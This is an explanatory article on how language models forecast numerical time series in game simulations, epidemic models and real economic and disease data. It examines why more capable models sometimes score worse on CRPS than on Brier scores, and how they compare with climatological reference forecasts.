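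Suppose a treasury holds 100 gold and is growing quickly. One model forecasts a 90th percentile of 300, and another forecasts 1,000. If the treasury grows to 800, the quantile loss is 0.9 × 500 = 450 for the lower forecast and 0.1 × 200 = 20 for the higher one. If a war leaves the treasury at 100, the lower forecast has a loss of 20 and the higher one a loss of 90. The higher forecast therefore has a greater loss when growth breaks, but a lower average loss if growth continues in more than 14 per cent of cases.

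A high 90th percentile is therefore a mistake only when compounded growth puts it far above any likely outcome. With a 90th percentile of 10,000, the loss is 920 if the treasury reaches 800 and 990 if it falls back to 100. Both losses are larger than the cautious model's.

The models' upper quantiles were too low on average. At turn 270, only 61 per cent of outcomes for the four quantities fell below the 90th percentile, where a calibrated forecast would have 90 per cent. The more capable models came closer to 90 per cent, with a correlation of +0.53. Their CRPS was still worse, because it also depends on how far outcomes fall from the forecast, while calibration measures only how often they exceed a quantile. At the lower end, Lee and colleagues report that about half of treasury outcomes, rather than 10 per cent, fell below the stated 10th percentile at the longest lead times.

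### Simulated epidemics and straight lines

A strategy game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics. They used the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered. Each day

new infections = β·S·I/N,

where β is the transmission rate, and a fraction γ of infectious people recover. Cases grow almost exponentially at first. At some point between days 70 and 149, a public-health measure cuts β by 30 to 70 per cent, and cases peak and decline. The language models saw the first 60 days as a list of numbers without a label and forecast up to 210 days ahead.

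With β = 0.375 and γ = 0.15, near the middle of the ranges used, infections initially grow by 22.5 per cent a day. At that rate, they would multiply by about 3 × 10¹⁸ in 210 days, but no simulated population had more than a million people. A model that estimates the growth rate accurately and extrapolates it will therefore be wrong by an enormous factor, while a model that predicts little growth will not.

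In the epidemic test, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. In a control with linear growth before the same kind of sudden drop, it was +0.61, and it was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone evidently does not reverse the correlation. Merrill and colleagues did not test accelerating growth that continues, so it is unknown whether a drop is necessary for the reversal. Every epidemic in the test eventually declined, so extrapolating the growth could not improve accuracy at the longest lead times.

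They also tried to separate the effect of a model's size from that of its training. Meta's Llama 3.1 comes in versions with 70 and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Each size is available as a base model, which only continues text, and as an "instruct" model, which is trained further to act as an assistant. All four models continued the same 100 epidemics and 100 straight-line series, this time without a crash in the straight lines.

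| Llama 3.1 version | Epidemics, median CRPS | Epidemics, trimmed mean CRPS | Straight lines, trimmed mean CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70 billion, instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405 billion, base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405 billion, instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

*Forecasts 210 days ahead, from Merrill and colleagues. The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series.*

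Larger model size and further training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse than either did alone. In the smaller model, further training hardly changed the CRPS on the typical series but raised it at least tenfold on 41 per cent of series. In the larger model, it raised the CRPS at least tenfold on 63 per cent of series, and the median CRPS rose 34-fold. Average scores on such series depend mostly on how often a model forecasts an implausibly large number.

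### Measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues then tried real series, again without saying what the numbers were.

| Series | Forecast | Models | Correlation of capability with accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases, 60 countries | Up to 210 days | 30 | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities | 36 months | 30 | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
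| Consumer prices, 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | 30 | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| Measles cases, 1,339 state seasons | 20 weeks | 28 | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

*From Merrill and colleagues.*

They chose the first three because a break had followed. The house-price histories, for instance, end in December 2005, shortly before the US housing crash. Scoring only growth that broke rewards a forecaster who never predicts growth, the mirror image of the forecaster's dilemma. The results can show that the reversal occurs outside simulations, but not how often users would encounter it. The samples are also smaller than they look, since the 19 cities went through the same national boom and bust.

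Measles is a fairer test because the researchers used every season from 1928 to 1962 with adequate data, regardless of how the season turned out. The models saw 12 weeks of data from the start of each season's rise. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, reached zero by about eight weeks, and was −0.42 at 16 weeks. Here too the result depends on which models are included. Without the three from the French company Mistral, the 16-week correlation is about half as large and not significant.

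The explanation that growth broke does not fit measles very well. At 16 weeks ahead, only 21 per cent of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile and only 10 per cent below their median, so in most seasons the epidemic had grown well beyond what the models expected. Merrill and colleagues argue that the more capable models' high 90th percentiles hurt their scores most in routine seasons with few cases. But the loss weights each case above the 90th percentile nine times as heavily as each case below it. With 79 per cent of outcomes above and 21 per cent below, the 90th percentile's average overshoot would have to be about 34 times its average shortfall to contribute as much to the loss.

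Some overshoots were easily that large. Five models had an average CRPS above 100,000 cases at 20 weeks, whereas the Mistral models, among the best, scored around 400 at 16 weeks. The negative correlation for measles therefore probably reflects a minority of extreme overshoots more than a general tendency to expect too much growth. Scoring the logarithms of the counts would show how much of the correlation remains when extreme overshoots have less influence.

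The same exercise found no reversal for influenza. The correlation was +0.14 in 50 regional seasons of recent US data and +0.22 in explosive epidemics from 1919 to 1951. Merrill and colleagues had specified in advance that the effect required accelerating growth, and they attribute the null result to influenza's milder rise. Neither figure differs significantly from zero, and the second comes from only seven models, so a modest reversal is still possible.

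Merrill and colleagues call all these breaks "regime change", but an epidemic's peak is not a regime shift in the sense of a lasting change in the process. Measles rose and fell every season, and earlier seasons in the same state would have shown roughly when. A climatological forecast grouped by week would have included the turn from growth to decline. The models could not make such a forecast because they were given only 12 numbers, with no date or place.

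Most of these tests also limited how long the models could reason before answering, which probably matters little at long lead times. When three of the most capable models were allowed to reason at length about a sample of measles seasons, their scores at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed. In the Freeciv test, which used the models' default settings, the correlation was −0.56 among the 11 models that did reason.

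### Why the Brier score reverses the verdict

Freeciv also supplies yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury will exceed a given amount. On these, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a correlation of +0.45. The form of the question does not explain the difference from the CRPS results. Merrill and colleagues used the five quantiles that models had given for the four quantities that can fall to calculate the probability that each outcome would exceed the median actual value. More capable models did better on the Brier score of these probabilities (a correlation of +0.50) but worse on the CRPS of the same forecasts (−0.51).

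For example, suppose ten series all stand at 100, then six grow to 1,000 and four fall to 50. A cautious model gives each series an 80 per cent chance of staying at 100 and a 20 per cent chance of reaching 1,000. A bold model gives each a 40 per cent chance of staying at 100 and a 60 per cent chance of reaching 5,000.

| Threshold | Series that exceed it | Cautious model's Brier score | Bold model's Brier score |
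|---|---|---|---|
| Between 50 and 100 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Between 100 and 1,000 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Between 1,000 and 5,000 | 0% | 0 | 0.36 |
| CRPS (sum over all thresholds) | | 380 | 1,676 |

At a threshold of 500, the bold model scores clearly better because it assigns the right probability to continued growth, and the Brier score at 500 is the same whether the model forecasts 1,000 or 5,000. The CRPS also counts the thresholds between 1,000 and 5,000, which the bold model gives a 60 per cent chance of being exceeded, though they never are.

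For measles, Merrill and colleagues varied the threshold from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. The more capable models had better Brier scores at every threshold, and the researchers conclude that the reversal does not depend on the choice of threshold. But a tenth of actual outcomes were above the highest threshold tested. If the damage comes from forecasts far above any actual outcome, as in the example, no threshold in this range can reveal it. The researchers recommend also testing thresholds in the upper tail, but to detect such damage, these would need to include values that have never occurred.

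Other benchmarks for language-model forecasting, including the original ForecastBench, consist mostly of yes-or-no questions and would miss this failure. Whether the failure matters to a user depends on the decision. The bold forecast in the example is better for a hospital that only needs to know whether admissions will exceed its capacity, but a hospital that orders supplies in proportion to the upper quantile would waste most of them.

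### Telling the models what the numbers are

A general warning that the trend "may or may not continue" did not help with COVID-19 (the correlation was −0.60 with the warning included) and made little difference for hyperinflation (−0.50), but it weakened the reversal for house prices (−0.26).

The effects of naming the subject varied widely. When the prompt gave the country and starting date of a COVID-19 series, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. This is weak evidence of better forecasting, because the model may have used the place and date to reproduce the outcome from its training data. For house prices, naming the city and the index also removed the reversal, possibly for the same reason.

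The measles test avoids that problem. Merrill and colleagues added one sentence identifying the series as a communicable disease in a population, without naming the disease, place or year. At 20 weeks, the correlation went from −0.50 to −0.08 in the 23 models with nearly complete answers. At 12 weeks, it moved only from −0.49 to −0.39. This context, which implies that the growth will end, seems to have been enough to limit many of the longest extrapolations, though the correlation could also have changed because the weaker models got worse.

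Naming the subject did not change the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly what was happening to each economy at the time. When forecasting Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

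### A reference built from other worlds

A correlation ranks models against one another, so it cannot show whether any of them would have lost to a historical distribution. The June paper on ForecastBench-Sim offers little help because its only simple baseline, used in a pilot with ten people and 24 questions, spreads the probability evenly over five ranges. The participants' average forecast scored 0.154 and the even spread scored 0.152, where lower is better.

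*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), a longer paper from November on an expanded version of the benchmark, supplies the missing comparison. It tests 24 models, including several released since the May study, such as Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Alongside Freeciv, the benchmark now includes Micropolis, the open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, and Starsim, which simulates epidemics person by person. The paper also replays each starting point 1,000 times with different random numbers, so forecasts can be scored against a distribution of outcomes instead of a single one.

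They call the reference "climatological change". To forecast a civilization's number of cities at turn 150, for example, they collect the changes in city count between turns 60 and 150 across the replays of the other games. They then add the quantiles of those changes to the civilization's current number of cities. If the median change in the other games was +3, the median forecast is three more cities than now. For questions that count events after turn 60, such as captured cities, the forecast is the distribution of counts in the other games. The method resembles the "dynamic climatology" that Smith and colleagues built for global temperature, except that the past changes come from other games.

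No model beat this reference in Freeciv at any lead time.

| Turn | Reference | Best model | Average of 24 models | Best model's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.42 | −1.2 |
| 120 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.81 | −1.8 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 0.78 | −1.2 |
| 180 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 | −1.3 |
| 210 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 1.04 | −1.5 |

*Normalised CRPS, from Lee and colleagues (November 2026). Lower is better. The skill is calculated from their unrounded scores.*

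The models' forecasts were too narrow, too low or both. Their 90 per cent intervals contained between 22 and 77 per cent of outcomes, depending on the model. At turn 210, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56 per cent of the time instead of the expected 25 per cent. Lee and colleagues find the same problem in the measles series, where outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82 per cent of the time at 20 weeks.

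Most quantities in Freeciv grow strongly after turn 60, and events such as captures have hardly begun by then. The reference had a large advantage in forecasting these changes because it drew on thousands of replays of other games, while the models had only the report and whatever they had learned about Freeciv in training. A forecast that everything would stay at its turn-60 value, with no further events, did worse than every model. The models therefore forecast growth, but much less than someone with a record of other games would have.

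In Micropolis, 11 of the 24 models beat the reference overall. When forecasting three game years ahead, 20 beat it, but at ten years only 7 did. As in weather forecasting, knowledge of the current state becomes less useful as lead time increases, while the historical distribution loses much less of its value.

In Starsim, 18 models beat the reference 20 days ahead and 19 beat it 40 days ahead. The reference is poor there because it pools three other epidemics with different transmission rates. A forecast from the SIR equations, started from the numbers in the report, is a better test. Only seven models beat it, even though it gives a single value with no spread.

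*CivWorldBench* (2026), a separate benchmark built on Freeciv, also measures eleven language models against fixed references labeled floor, expert and ceiling.

### Does the reversal persist in newer models?

In the November tests, more capable models had better CRPS in all three simulators. The correlation was +0.82 in Micropolis, +0.75 in Starsim and +0.59 in Freeciv, where it was positive at every lead time. In the May study, the Freeciv correlation at turn 210 had been −0.36.

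The newer models may be better at this, but the questions also changed. None of the 300 numerical Freeciv questions in November concerns a treasury, the only quantity for which the reversal was significant. Only 45 concern territory, population or the number of cities, the other quantities that can fall. Most of the 300 count events after turn 60, so they give a model no established growth to extrapolate too far. The two results are compatible, and testing the newer models on the May questions would show whether the reversal persists.

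Starsim comes closer to the original conditions, since its epidemics grow quickly and then die out. But its reports include the name of the disease model, the population, the transmission rate and the length of infection. A capable language model can infer from these that the epidemic must end, which was impossible with the unlabelled numbers in May. Its success is consistent with the measles test, in which one sentence about the subject removed most of the reversal at 20 weeks.

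None of the simulators contains a regime shift. The rules stay the same in every world, which is ideal for a reference built from past outcomes. To test whether language models can depart from the historical distribution when they should, one could build the reference from games played under one set of rules and then ask about games played under another. The models would need to be told about the new rules, because otherwise they would have no more information about the shift than the reference contains.
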